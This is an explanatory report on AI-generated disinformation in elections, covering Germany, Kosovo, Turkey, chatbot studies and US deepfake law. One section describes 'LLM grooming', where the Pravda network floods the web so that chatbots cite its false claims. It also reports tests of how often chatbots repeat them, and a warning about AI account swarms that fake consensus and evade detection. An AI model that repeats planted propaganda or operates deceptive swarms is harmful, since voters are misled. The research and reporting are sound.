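To blame a government for a fake video, an investigator has to establish that the video is fake, that a known network spread it, that the network works from a particular country, and that the state directs it. The evidence usually gets weaker at each step. A detector's 99% score applies only to the first step, and a fake made by someone with no ties to a government could get the same score.

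Shared accounts are fairly good evidence of a common network, but several clients could rent the same accounts. A plot similar to earlier videos is weaker evidence, because anyone who read about the Walz video could copy it. Graphika's high confidence and Linvill's "likely" both refer to who ran the operation, and neither means that anyone has traced an order from Moscow.

AI companies have evidence that nobody else can see. When operators use a chatbot to draft reports to their bosses, the company can read about their targets, staff and pay. Linvill observed that the Russians in the Latin American case used AI as a shortcut, which helped get them caught. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* argues that AI companies should publish such findings regularly, as social media companies already do. Each company's findings would cover only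 operators who used its service. An operator who downloads an open model and runs it privately leaves no prompts for a company to read. Outsiders also can't easily check a company's account of its own logs.

Governments can add intercepted messages and payment records, but they often keep these secret and can take a long time to go public.

### Germany's 2025 election

Before Germany's federal election of February 23, 2025, the investigative newsroom Correctiv and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found about 100 German-language websites that they linked to the influence operation Storm-1516. The operators had filled many of the sites with AI-written articles to make them look like established local news. Some sites then published an invented scandal, often with a video of a supposed witness, and sympathetic influencers shared it on X and Telegram. The targets included Robert Habeck,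 the Green candidate for chancellor, whom the operation falsely accused of sexual abuse.

Correctiv and NewsGuard connected the sites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. Dougan has denied working for the Russian government. In December 2025, the German foreign ministry formally blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, for the campaign and summoned the Russian ambassador. Russia rejected the accusation.

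Days before the vote, the same network spread videos that seemed to show officials in Hamburg shredding ballots for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), and ballots in Leipzig that omitted the party's name. Authorities said both were fake. Making them mainly required printed paper and a camera. Two other Russia-linked operations, Matryoshka and Doppelgänger, were active at the same time. Doppelgänger copies the websites of real newspapers.

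The AfD won 20.8% of the vote, close to its share in the final polls. This is evidence that the ballot videos didn't cause a large swing in the last days. Stories from earlier months could still have changed votes, because the final polls would already have reflected those changes.

The network has since targeted other countries. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes a campaign to undermine international trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine. Researchers have also accused the network of interfering in Hungary and France.

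### The Pravda network and chatbots' sources

Some Russian propaganda sites have almost no human readers. The Pravda network, which has no connection to the Soviet newspaper, consists of about 150 websites that automatically republish and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. NewsGuard reported that its main English-language site averaged only 955 visitors a month.

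One explanation for so many articles with so few readers is that they are meant for chatbots, a tactic the American Sunlight Project calls LLM grooming. A claim repeated on thousands of pages may enter a model's training text, or a chatbot may find a Pravda page in a web search and treat it as an ordinary news source. Web search is easier to exploit because a new page can appear in the results within days, especially when no reliable outlet has written about the claim.

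In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to a Pravda page. But NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a leading way that assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce disinformation, which an ordinary voter would rarely do.

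Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much less in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). Only 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. The references appeared mostly in answers about obscure subjects that better outlets hadn't covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in reliable coverage explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

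The two tests' results are closer than they seem. NewsGuard's 56 links are 12% of its answers, not far from the other test's 8%. The results differ mainly in how often the chatbots endorsed the claims, which depends heavily on which claims the testers picked and how they phrased the questions. Later in 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found that phrasing mattered when it put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots. The chatbots cited sources tied to the Russian state in about a tenth of their answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of their answers to questions worded to get a pro-Russian response.

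In an election, the risk is probably greatest when a new rumour is about a little-known candidate, because a planted article might be all the chatbot finds. Alyukov and colleagues' explanation also suggests that publishing a fact-check quickly would help, because it gives the chatbot a better source to cite.

### Swarms of AI accounts

In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* about AI swarms, which would be more ambitious than any of these campaigns. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. Posting the same text at the same time often exposed older botnets. A swarm could avoid this pattern and join a community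 months before mentioning an election.

The main danger they describe is false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by how many others seem to agree, so a hundred seemingly independent neighbours may be more convincing than one stranger. A swarm could also test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work, harass politicians or journalists, and fill the web with text that future models would be trained on.

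Some techniques that an AI influence operation could use have already appeared online. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found 1,140 accounts on X that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts, many of them promoting cryptocurrency sites. They found the network because some accounts had mistakenly posted the chatbot's standard refusal messages, so a more careful operator might have escaped notice. Researchers at the University of Zurich later posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. Some comments came from invented people, including a rape victim. The experiment showed that AI accounts could pass as human in a real community, although people reviewed the comments before posting them and the accounts did not work together to fake agreement.

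A large, self-directed swarm that changes an election has been predicted but not yet observed. The autumn 2026 operations were much simpler: Matryoshka's bots bought views, the accusation against Talarico began with about 15 accounts, and the Iranian operators' batches of comments got few replies. These are only the operations that investigators caught, and a good swarm would be harder to catch. But it would have to influence many people to be worth running, and an effect that large should eventually show up in polls, even if the accounts looked genuine.

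Researchers also have little direct evidence about how persuasive a swarm would be. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment tested hidden arguments from a single assistant, whereas a swarm would work by making it seem that many people agree. To test this effect, researchers could build a closed social network for volunteers, randomly vary how many of the other users are AI accounts arguing for one side, and measure whether opinions shift as that number rises.

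## Why nationality and party keep appearing in these incidents

The AI Incident Database often identifies people by country, language or party. Its labels include "American voters", "Spanish-speaking American voters", "Voters in Kosovo" and "Supporters of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan", Turkey's president. Editors may find these labels convenient. Attackers may choose their targets by country and party, and many fakes may accuse a politician of betraying the nation. People may be readier to believe a fake that suits their own side, or AI tools may be less reliable in some languages. Several of these explanations could be true at once. If the labels are only an editorial habit, nobody can use them to work out who is most at risk.

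### How editors use the labels

A party label in an incident record can refer to the alleged deployers (the people who used the AI system) or to the people harmed. AI Incident Database's *Incident 544*, which covers Turkey's 2023 presidential election, lists Erdoğan's supporters as alleged deployers, along with actors aligned with the Russian government. The harmed parties include the opposition candidates Muharrem İnce and Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu and the general public of Turkey.

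Some evidence supports the deployer label. Erdoğan showed a campaign rally a manipulated video that linked Kılıçdaroğlu to the PKK, an outlawed Kurdish militant group. Ünker and Sparrow (2023), in a fact check for the German broadcaster DW, report that Erdoğan said the manipulation didn't concern him. Turkish Minute later reported, citing a journalist's account of a Meta report, that a network of accounts promoting Erdoğan's party had spread the clip. Meta took the network down. But Erdoğan won 52% of the runoff vote, and most of those voters presumably had nothing to do with the video.

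The editors have revised this entry. In September 2025, the AI Incident Database's *Recep Tayyip Erdoğan* page still named the president as the deployer. An older copy listed only the two candidates as harmed, so the editors added the Turkish public later.

This supports the simplest explanation, that national labels come from the way editors describe the public. Each election has its own electorate, so "Voters in Kosovo" is a natural name for the people a fake might mislead. Editors also use national labels outside politics. The AI Incident Database's *General public of Turkey* page includes a couple in Samsun who reportedly lost 1.5 million lira to scammers using an apparently AI-generated investment video. The couple's nationality had no obvious bearing on the fraud.

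The labels are also inconsistent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1516* (2026) covers three videos of supposed expatriates rejecting Albin Kurti at Pristina Airport. It lists twelve harmed parties, including voters in Kosovo but not the expatriates whose views were faked. *Incident 1521*, on later videos of the same kind, does list the Kosovo diaspora. The database's entry on AI videos set at the airport eleven days before the first three lists the general public of Kosovo but not its voters. Editors created both airport entries on the same day in June 2026, so a change of policy can't explain the difference.

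Many fakes are about nationality or party, so labelling can't be the whole explanation. Whoever made the airport videos chose to show expatriates and had them reject a particular politician. An editor who avoided national and party labels would still have to describe those choices.

### Kosovo's elections of December 2025 and June 2026

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and Serbia still doesn't recognise it. Most people in Kosovo are ethnic Albanians, and many have relatives working in western Europe. The bloc led by Vetëvendosje, the party of acting prime minister Kurti, won 49.3% of the vote in the December 28 election, according to preliminary results in OSW's *Snap elections in Kosovo* (2025). The Democratic Party of Kosovo (PDK) came second with 21% and the Democratic League of Kosovo (LDK) third with 13.6%. The new parliament failed to elect a president, which forced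 another election on June 7.

The diaspora was especially important in December because many expatriates come home for the holidays. Koha's *Beteja per voten e mergates* reports that parties held meetings for them in Switzerland and Norway before the official campaign began. A video of expatriates arriving at the airport and talking about their vote was therefore believable.

Prishtina Insight's *Disinformation and AI-Generated Videos Surged During Kosovo’s Early Elections* reports that the fake airport videos showed supposed expatriates endorsing or opposing candidates from both the LDK and Vetëvendosje. The videos imitated live broadcasts and used local television logos. The Facebook page behind the three anti-Kurti videos had just over 40 followers, so few people would have seen them unless others shared them.

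The TikTok videos that imitated television news reached far more people and favoured Vetëvendosje. Although they carried an "AI-generated" label and the logo of OpenAI's Sora, the fact-checking site hibrid.info concluded in *Resilience to Misinformation in Kosovo's Election Period* that many viewers thought they were real. The site treats high engagement with AI videos as a sign that people believe them, but this is weak evidence, since people also like and share videos they know are fake.

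Before the June election, two Facebook pages allegedly circulated clips in which synthetic people gave street interviews as ordinary citizens, as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1522* describes. Other fakes connected politicians with Serbia. Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo’s Online Space Filled with AI-Generated Disinformation Ahead of Snap Elections* lists several:

- Dejona Mihali, a Vetëvendosje official, meeting the Serbian president, Aleksandar Vučić
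- Sami Lushtaku, the mayor of Skenderaj, in a car with Milan Radoičić, a Serbian politician suspected of involvement in an armed attack at Banjska in northern Kosovo
- Bedri Hamza, the PDK's candidate for prime minister, in place of the Yugoslav leader Tito on a newspaper front page from 1981
- Kurti in the robes of an Orthodox cleric

The AI Incident Database's *Voters in Kosovo* page lists eleven incidents. At least four involve invented popular support, and three link local politicians to Vučić or Radoičić. The rest include a made-up quarrel between Kurti and the former president Vjosa Osmani, and an altered image suggesting improper conduct by two members of parliament.

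### Who chooses the target

Attackers choose voters who can give them what they want. A foreign government may care who runs a particular country, while a domestic attacker usually wants to weaken a rival party. The targets' nationality and party would then reflect the attackers' aims.

There is good evidence of foreign interest in Kosovo's elections. Hibrid.info counted 74 articles about the October 2025 local elections that the Russian outlets Sputnik Serbia and RT Balkan published in the month around the vote. The articles promoted the Serb List, the party closest to the Serbian government, and blamed Kurti for tensions. The Geopost's *Artificial intelligence as a tool of Russian propaganda in Kosovo’s electoral process* describes an Albanian-language site in Russia's Pravda network that called Kurti a "Serbophobe" two days before the December vote. Eugen Cakolli of the Kosovo Democratic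 Institute told Prishtina Insight that sponsored articles from Serbian and Russian outlets had helped nearly wipe out some Serb opposition parties.

Articles like these don't show who made the AI videos. The AI Incident Database attributes the airport and TikTok videos to unidentified "information manipulation actors in Kosovo", and it also attributes the TikTok videos to actors who favoured Vetëvendosje. Fabricated posts targeted all four main parties before the June vote. This looks more like domestic supporters attacking rival parties than a single foreign campaign, although an operation meant only to spread distrust might also target every party.

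Party rivalry explains much of the American pattern too, since Republican sponsors paid for most of the AI ads in 2026. But it can't explain the primaries, where Ken Paxton and John Cornyn made fakes of each other though they belong to the same party. Some anonymous page owners may also care more about attracting viewers than about who wins.

### Disloyalty as the accusation

Nationality also appears in these incidents because many fakes accuse a politician of disloyalty to the nation. The Turkish video linked Kılıçdaroğlu to a group that had fought the state for decades. In Michigan, the ad against Abdul El-Sayed used a board game with cards reading "Death to America".

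A forger can easily use a picture to accuse someone of disloyalty. The image of Lushtaku and Radoičić needs no invented speech, because people in Kosovo know who Radoičić is and can imagine the conversation. The same picture would mean nothing in most other countries, so a forger needs some local knowledge. This is another reason to suspect domestic makers in Kosovo, though a foreign operation could hire someone who has that knowledge.

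Ethnicity and family origin can serve the same purpose. One fabricated quotation had Osmani and the LDK's leader promising to "send Kurti to Montenegro", where his family comes from. In 2025, a fake video of Dimal Basha of Vetëvendosje appeared minutes after parliament elected him speaker. It showed him claiming to be the father of Kosovo's Ashkali, an ethnic minority. The video gained more than 80,000 views in under eight hours, according to Prishtina Insight's *AI-Generated Content Threatens Information Credibility in Kosovo*.

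Many other fakes have nothing to do with loyalty. One showed another politician, Besnik Tahiri, surrounded by piles of cash, which suggests corruption. Prishtina Insight describes stories of collaboration with Serbia as particularly effective at election time, but doesn't cite any measurement of their effect. Such stories may be common because forgers expect them to work. People made these accusations long before AI, and anyone with ordinary editing software could have put Hamza on the front page.

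### Believing what suits one's own side

A person's partisan identity, their sense of belonging to a party or camp, could affect which fakes they believe. Researchers have to separate this from the ability to tell real material from fake. Suppose (the numbers are invented) a Democrat judges equal numbers of real and fake clips:

| Clips | Real clips she accepts | Fakes she accepts | Difference | Correct answers |
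|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering to Democrats | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 70% |
| Flattering to Republicans | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 70% |

In both rows, she accepts real clips 40 points more often than fake ones and gets 70% of her answers right. But she is 30 points more likely to accept a clip, real or fake, if it flatters her own side. Her accuracy doesn't reveal this bias because it is the same in both rows.

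*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third factor, a person's general leaning toward calling things true or false. Someone who thinks everything is fake will catch every deepfake but also reject every genuine recording.

Research on written news supports the partisan explanation fairly well. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies, found that people more often called news true when it matched their ideology. This bias was stronger among people with better analytical skills. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a study in which Americans more readily believed false stories criticising the opposing party, and another in which people in Ireland were more likely to "remember" an invented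 scandal if it made the other side look bad.

For video and images, the evidence of bias is clearer with real material than with fakes. Participants in Barari, Lucas and Munger's 2020 study tended to dismiss real clips that embarrassed their own side. One clip caught Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president, and according to WashU, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed it was authentic. Another real clip showed Donald Trump urging people to take precautions against COVID-19, and 81% of Republicans but only 58% of Democrats accepted it.

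Democrats were less accurate on both clips, so these results alone could mean they were more suspicious of everything. To rule that out, researchers also need to test real clips that embarrass Republicans or flatter Democrats. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* describes a more balanced experiment in which 1,800 people judged political images from a pool of 40. Half were real and half AI-generated, with equal numbers favouring each party. Participants called 59% of the images they saw AI-generated. They correctly identified 82% of the AI images but only 64% of the real ones, and often rejected real photographs that conflicted with their partisan views.

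A smaller study found no such pattern for deepfake videos. In *Role of Partisanship in Detection of Political Audio-visual Deepfakes*, Kumar, Burtscher and Eckhardt (2025) surveyed 400 US voters, who weren't significantly better at spotting deepfakes that conflicted with their politics. A sample that small could miss a modest effect. If each person had judged one clip and the groups were equal in size, the study could easily have missed a gap of less than about ten percentage points. Several clips per person would make the test more sensitive.

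Partisanship may also have little effect on how people judge very crude or very convincing fakes, because nearly everyone rejects the crude ones and accepts the convincing ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi tested written news items and found that people were, on average, about as accurate with AI-generated misinformation as with human-written misinformation. An AI warning signal did not significantly change their average accuracy either, but their mistakes closely followed their ideology.

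Partisan belief therefore helps explain why a politician's supporters may dismiss a genuine recording and be ready to believe an attack on the other side. It explains national labels much less well, because most of these studies compare parties within one country. This explanation is also untested in Kosovo, where the fact-checkers counted posts and engagement but didn't ask viewers what they believed.

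### Differences between languages

AI safeguards and detectors may work less well in some languages, which would leave speakers of those languages more exposed. Chatbots answer less accurately in Spanish, which is a clear reason to treat "Spanish-speaking American voters" as a separate group. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested leading audio deepfake detectors on political speech in Brazilian Portuguese and found that they performed poorly.

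This doesn't show that the language itself was the problem. The results depended more on the software used to make a fake and how much of the recording it altered than on the speaker's demographic group. Detectors often do badly on material unlike what they were trained on, so they could also do badly on new English recordings. A fair test would use the same voice software, recording quality and type of speech in both languages.

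The evidence from Kosovo supports this explanation less than any of the others. hibrid.info checked 70 misleading stories in Albanian and 15 in Serbian between October and December 2025, but the difference is partly due to how much material there was in each language. The Serbian stories were mostly conspiracy theories, and two-thirds came from news outlets. The site noticed robotic voices in some of the airport videos, which could mean that speech software handled Albanian poorly, though English deepfakes have had the same flaw.

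Albanian is spoken in Albania and North Macedonia as well as Kosovo. If weak safeguards in Albanian were the main cause, speakers in all three places should be exposed, and a label that named only Kosovo would be too narrow.

### How supporters are harmed

Supporters can be harmed even when nobody attacks their candidate. The most familiar harm is deception. Before the December vote, posts falsely showed Hashim Thaçi, a former president in detention in The Hague, urging people to support Kurti. Similar posts used another former president and a former prime minister. Imer Mushkolaj, who directs Kosovo's press council and had himself been falsely quoted, told Prishtina Insight that such fakes mainly target people who trust the public figures in them.

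Supporters' opinion of a candidate may also have the most room to fall. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. Some watched a deepfake of the Democrat Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacking immigrants. Most viewers found the videos hard to believe but still thought less of the politicians afterwards.

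The damage was greatest among people who had liked the politician beforehand. Opponents' views changed little, mostly because they already rated the politician so low. So an attack can hurt a candidate most among supporters, even though they may be less willing to believe it. The effect had largely faded within a week. A fact-check made people even less likely to believe the video, but it didn't repair the politician's reputation.

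Forgers harm supporters in a different way when they fake popular backing. Suppose (again with invented numbers) a voter sees ten real street interviews, split evenly between two parties, and ten fake ones that all favour the first. Now 15 of the 20 people seem to support the first party. The voter may decide that the race is over, or that everyone else knows something good about that party.

False polls can make a party appear to have support without using AI. hibrid.info found more than 50 TikTok posts with invented results for the December election, which drew millions of views. Fake support can even hurt the party it is meant to help. Vetëvendosje had many real supporters, but people who had heard about the AI-generated ones had some reason to doubt a genuine interview.

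A fake can also misrepresent what people stand for. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1524* includes a video that allegedly altered an LDK picture of its youth members. In October 2025, an AI-generated video showed a Serbian girl calling on Serbia to recognise Kosovo. Real people in either group might have had to tell friends or neighbours that they held no such views, and for a young Serb in northern Kosovo that could be risky.

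### Whose voters suffer most

The records can't show which country's voters are harmed most, because Kosovo's many entries depend heavily on local fact-checkers. The fact-checker hibrid.info published both reports in the records on the anti-Kurti airport videos and the only one on the fake street interviews. In June 2026, election observers from the Council of Europe also heard concerns about AI videos and fake accounts, but they relayed these concerns without measuring how many people had seen the material.

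Comparing parties is just as difficult. The fact-checking service Krypometër found 55 published items to be false during the December campaign, 47 of them about the election, the parties or politicians. Prishtina Insight doesn't break them down by party. Even a breakdown would show only whom the false items were about, not whom they affected, since an attack on Kurti might mislead his opponents, upset his supporters or do both.

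The Canadian study by Livernoche and colleagues reports political leaning only for the people who posted the images. It flagged 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts as deepfakes, compared with 3.9% from left-leaning ones. Part of this gap comes from the platforms they used. Deepfakes were more common on X, where nearly all the right-leaning posts appeared, while more than half of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky. If left-leaning accounts had split their posts across platforms as right-leaning ones did, and their flagged share on each platform had stayed the same, their overall figure would have been about 6.2%, which accounts for more than two-fifths of the gap. The rest is still a difference in what people posted, and posting a deepfake, such as a harmless joke image, doesn't make someone a victim.

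American studies offer limited evidence about which voters are easier to fool. In the meta-analysis, Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true news from false, and Kumar and colleagues found that progressives were the only ideological group significantly better at detecting deepfakes. Republicans might therefore believe more fakes if both parties' voters saw the same number. But the two groups don't see the same fakes, and most AI attack ads in 2026 targeted Democratic candidates. To find out which party's voters are harmed more, researchers would need to follow random samples from each party through a campaign, record which fakes they saw, and measure how their beliefs and votes changed.

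## Election rules in the United States

Congress has never passed a law on AI in political advertising, so the rules vary by state. Voters in Michigan and Georgia, for example, saw AI attack ads in 2026 under different rules. According to Solender, four states prohibited certain deepfakes in political ads as of October, and 27 more required sponsors to disclose some uses of AI. The other 19 did neither. Bills in Congress have stalled, partly over free speech, so federal agencies have had to rely on laws written long before voice cloning existed.

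### What older federal laws cover

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law, including a decades-old ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation". Under the ban, candidates and their agents may not pretend to speak for a rival in a way that damages the rival. In 2023, Public Citizen asked the commission to write a regulation applying the ban to deepfakes. The commission decided against a regulation in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation, which confirmed that the ban applies whatever technology is used and left the details to individual cases.

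Few of the 2026 ads would break this rule. An independent super PAC isn't a candidate's agent, so the ban doesn't cover it. The ban also targets messages that hide who is speaking, so a press release forged to look like it came from James Talarico's campaign would clearly break it. It is much more doubtful that the ban covers Ken Paxton's ad, which shows a synthetic Talarico but comes openly from Paxton's campaign. The law is more useful against fundraising scams, because a separate clause forbids anyone from posing as a candidate to collect donations. But from May 2025 until at least the end of that year, the commission had too few members to open an investigation.

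In February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls and broadcasting, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. Callers generally need a person's consent before they call a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice, while the rules for political calls to home landlines are looser. The Biden call was a recording, so the 1991 law presumably covered it already. The ruling matters more for software that talks to voters live. Trial judges can now reject the ruling, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that they don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the robocall law.

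In July 2024, the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to announce on air when a political ad contains AI-generated material, but it has not adopted the rule. Federal law prohibits television stations from censoring an ad in which a legally qualified candidate appears, so a station generally has to run such an ad even if it spots a deepfake in it. Stations may, however, reject ads from super PACs.

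### The penalties for the Biden robocall

In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, who ordered the Biden calls, $6 million under a law against displaying a misleading caller ID number with intent to cause harm. The fine would have been the same if a human had imitated Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom, which had vouched for the number, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

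New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. At his trial in June 2025, the defence argued that the primary wasn't a real election, because the national Democratic Party hadn't sanctioned it. It also argued that Kramer hadn't impersonated a candidate, because Biden hadn't entered the primary and his name wasn't in the recording. The jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges without giving reasons, so it may not have accepted either argument. Both arguments depended on the unusual circumstances of that primary and would be little help to someone who made the same call before a general election.

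The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the calls also sued, under the robocall law and a section of the Voting Rights Act that forbids intimidating voters. In late 2025 a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay the three voters $22,500, but he told the Associated Press that he wouldn't. It isn't clear whether he has paid any of the FCC's fine. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million of the roughly $7 million in total fines and damages, and no one is known to have agreed to pay the rest.

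### A ban and a disclosure rule

Minnesota's 2023 law bans election deepfakes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces its main provisions. Montana's 2025 law allows AI content if the sponsor adds a disclaimer. The law applies to negative ads, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

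| | Minnesota | Montana |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who shares a deepfake or arranges for its distribution | Campaigns, committees and other political speakers |
| Period | 90 days before an election or a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting has begun | 60 days before voting begins |
| State of mind | Knows or should know it is a deepfake, and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result | Intends to deceive voters |
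| Exemptions | Consent of the person shown; none for satire | Satire and parody; newscasts, news coverage and some paid ads |
| Penalties | Jail or a fine; state and local candidates forfeit their nomination or office | Civil and criminal penalties |

Neither law governs a Texas race, but Paxton's ad showing Talarico scribbling in a Bible is a useful test case for both. Paxton's campaign posted it on September 8, eight weeks before the election and within the period each state's law covers. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Leal, 2026) describes the voice and image as realistic but the scene as implausible. A notice that "certain video content" came from AI appears at the bottom of the screen after 20 seconds.

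Most of the case would be easy to prove under Minnesota's law, because Talarico didn't consent and Paxton obviously wanted to influence the result. It would be harder to prove that the deepfake was "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it showed real speech or conduct. Paxton's lawyers could say that nobody would believe a Senate candidate had crayoned over a Bible on camera. A prosecutor could answer that viewers might doubt the crayon scene and still believe the words. A conviction would be far from certain, and it wouldn't make Paxton forfeit a Senate seat, because the forfeiture rule covers only state and local candidates.

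The notice might satisfy Montana's law. If officials found the notice too late or too small, Paxton could still claim that the ad was satire. He would have a fair chance, because Montana's regulator has read that exemption broadly. The ad would then be legal, even though viewers would still hear Talarico's remarks with some of the wording changed.

Since 2019, Texas has banned deepfake videos made to deceive and distributed within 30 days of an election. Paxton's ad first appeared before that period, but any distribution from October 4 onward would have fallen within it. A broader bill that would have required political ads to disclose their use of AI passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate, and the Texas Tribune called the result a "free-for-all".

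### The free-speech case against these laws

Christopher Kohls, who publishes political parodies as "Mr Reagan", has challenged these laws in court. In July 2024 he posted a video in which an AI-generated Kamala Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected to the video. In September he signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

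One of them, AB 2839, applied to people who made or shared deceptive election material. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, it covered anyone who knowingly distributed such material "with malice" in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after. Judge John Mendez blocked it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. His reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

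1. If a law singles out speech by its subject, viewpoint or speaker, the state must show that it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. Lawyers call this test strict scrutiny.
2. AB 2839 did all three. It covered only elections, punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that could help one, and gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than Kohls.
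3. False speech is still protected unless it falls into a narrow category such as fraud or defamation, and AB 2839 went well beyond those categories.
4. California has a compelling interest in honest elections, but it had less restrictive ways to protect them.

The law therefore failed. The state's lawyers had agreed that strict scrutiny applied, but compared AB 2839 to laws against fraud and defamation, arguing that lies meant to manipulate voters do real damage. Mendez replied that a fraud case requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". Defamation law lets the injured person sue, but AB 2839 let anyone who received the material sue, including for damages, and they could also sue people who had only reposted it.

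The judge accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, citing the Biden robocall. The dispute was mainly about what else California could have done. He thought it could have punished only falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, allowed only the harmed candidates to sue, or relied on fact-checking, including the notes that X users write on each other's posts. California's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a government to counter.

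Michael Hameleers found that a fact-check didn't repair a politician's reputation, which gives the state's view some support. But under strict scrutiny, the state has to prove that milder measures would fail, so any real uncertainty about fact-checking counts against the law. That burden of proof probably affects the outcome more than any single study does.

California also pointed out that AB 2839 allowed satire if the maker labelled it. Mendez found that in many videos the label would have had to fill the screen, and wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state argued that parody doesn't claim to be an authentic record and so fell outside the law, but this was hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real.

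A legislature can fix some of these defects by requiring a smaller label or limiting who may sue. The bias against negative fakes is harder to fix, because a law that also banned flattering fakes, such as Jasmine Crockett's AI-generated crowd, would restrict more speech and be harder to defend as narrow.

California appealed in September 2025, but the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's own lawyers, describes arguments about AB 2655, the other bill Newsom signed, which applied to platforms. Mendez's ruling against AB 2839 did not affect a third California rule, which requires candidates and political committees to disclose when they use AI to create or substantially alter an ad. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) explained after the first ruling that this requirement still applied.

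### Minnesota's ban survives on procedure

Kohls also sued in Minnesota, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, refused to block Minnesota's law while the case continues. It didn't decide whether the law violates the right to free speech.

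The court held that Kohls had no standing because he hadn't shown that the law harmed him. It reasoned that his videos aren't deepfakes under the statute, since he labels them as parody and a reasonable viewer wouldn't take them as real. Kohls also argued that the law would deter other people from sharing his work, but the judges noted that he had no evidence of this and that users had shared the Harris video more than 240,000 times. On this reading of the statute, Kohls's original video was legal, but Franson's unlabeled copy arguably wasn't.

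Franson therefore had standing. But she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for, and the court held that the delay was enough to deny her emergency relief. She can still win at trial. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports that the Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the appeal and that the case is now on hold, possibly to be coordinated with a similar suit by X.

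Minnesota may find it hard to prove that milder measures wouldn't work. Its lawyers submitted two expert declarations arguing that more speech can't adequately counter deepfakes, but the judge excluded one of them because it cited a journal article that didn't exist. Jeff Hancock, who wrote that declaration, had used ChatGPT while preparing it.

Another Minnesota case suggests that Mendez's narrower alternatives carry some risk too, because a state can't assume it may punish every false statement about voting. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit (2026) ruled for a group of Minnesotans who wanted to say that certain felons can't vote, although state law allows felons to vote once they are out of prison. The lower court had thought the state could make this a crime. The case concerned people stating a belief about the law and didn't involve AI. A forger who invents a polling date has a much weaker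 claim to protection.

### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's law was closer to a disclosure rule, but a court struck it down too. The law banned recklessly distributing deceptive ads that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote, unless the ads carried a disclaimer. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged the law and won in January (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Judge Shanlyn Park found that it discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026), much as Mendez had found in California.

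The Montana dispute began with printed mailers from Accountability in State Government, a political committee run by the former legislator Dan Bartel. The committee criticised politicians' votes on gender-related bills by using AI to add pride flags and pronoun buttons to their photographs. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, and Bartel sued in May 2026.

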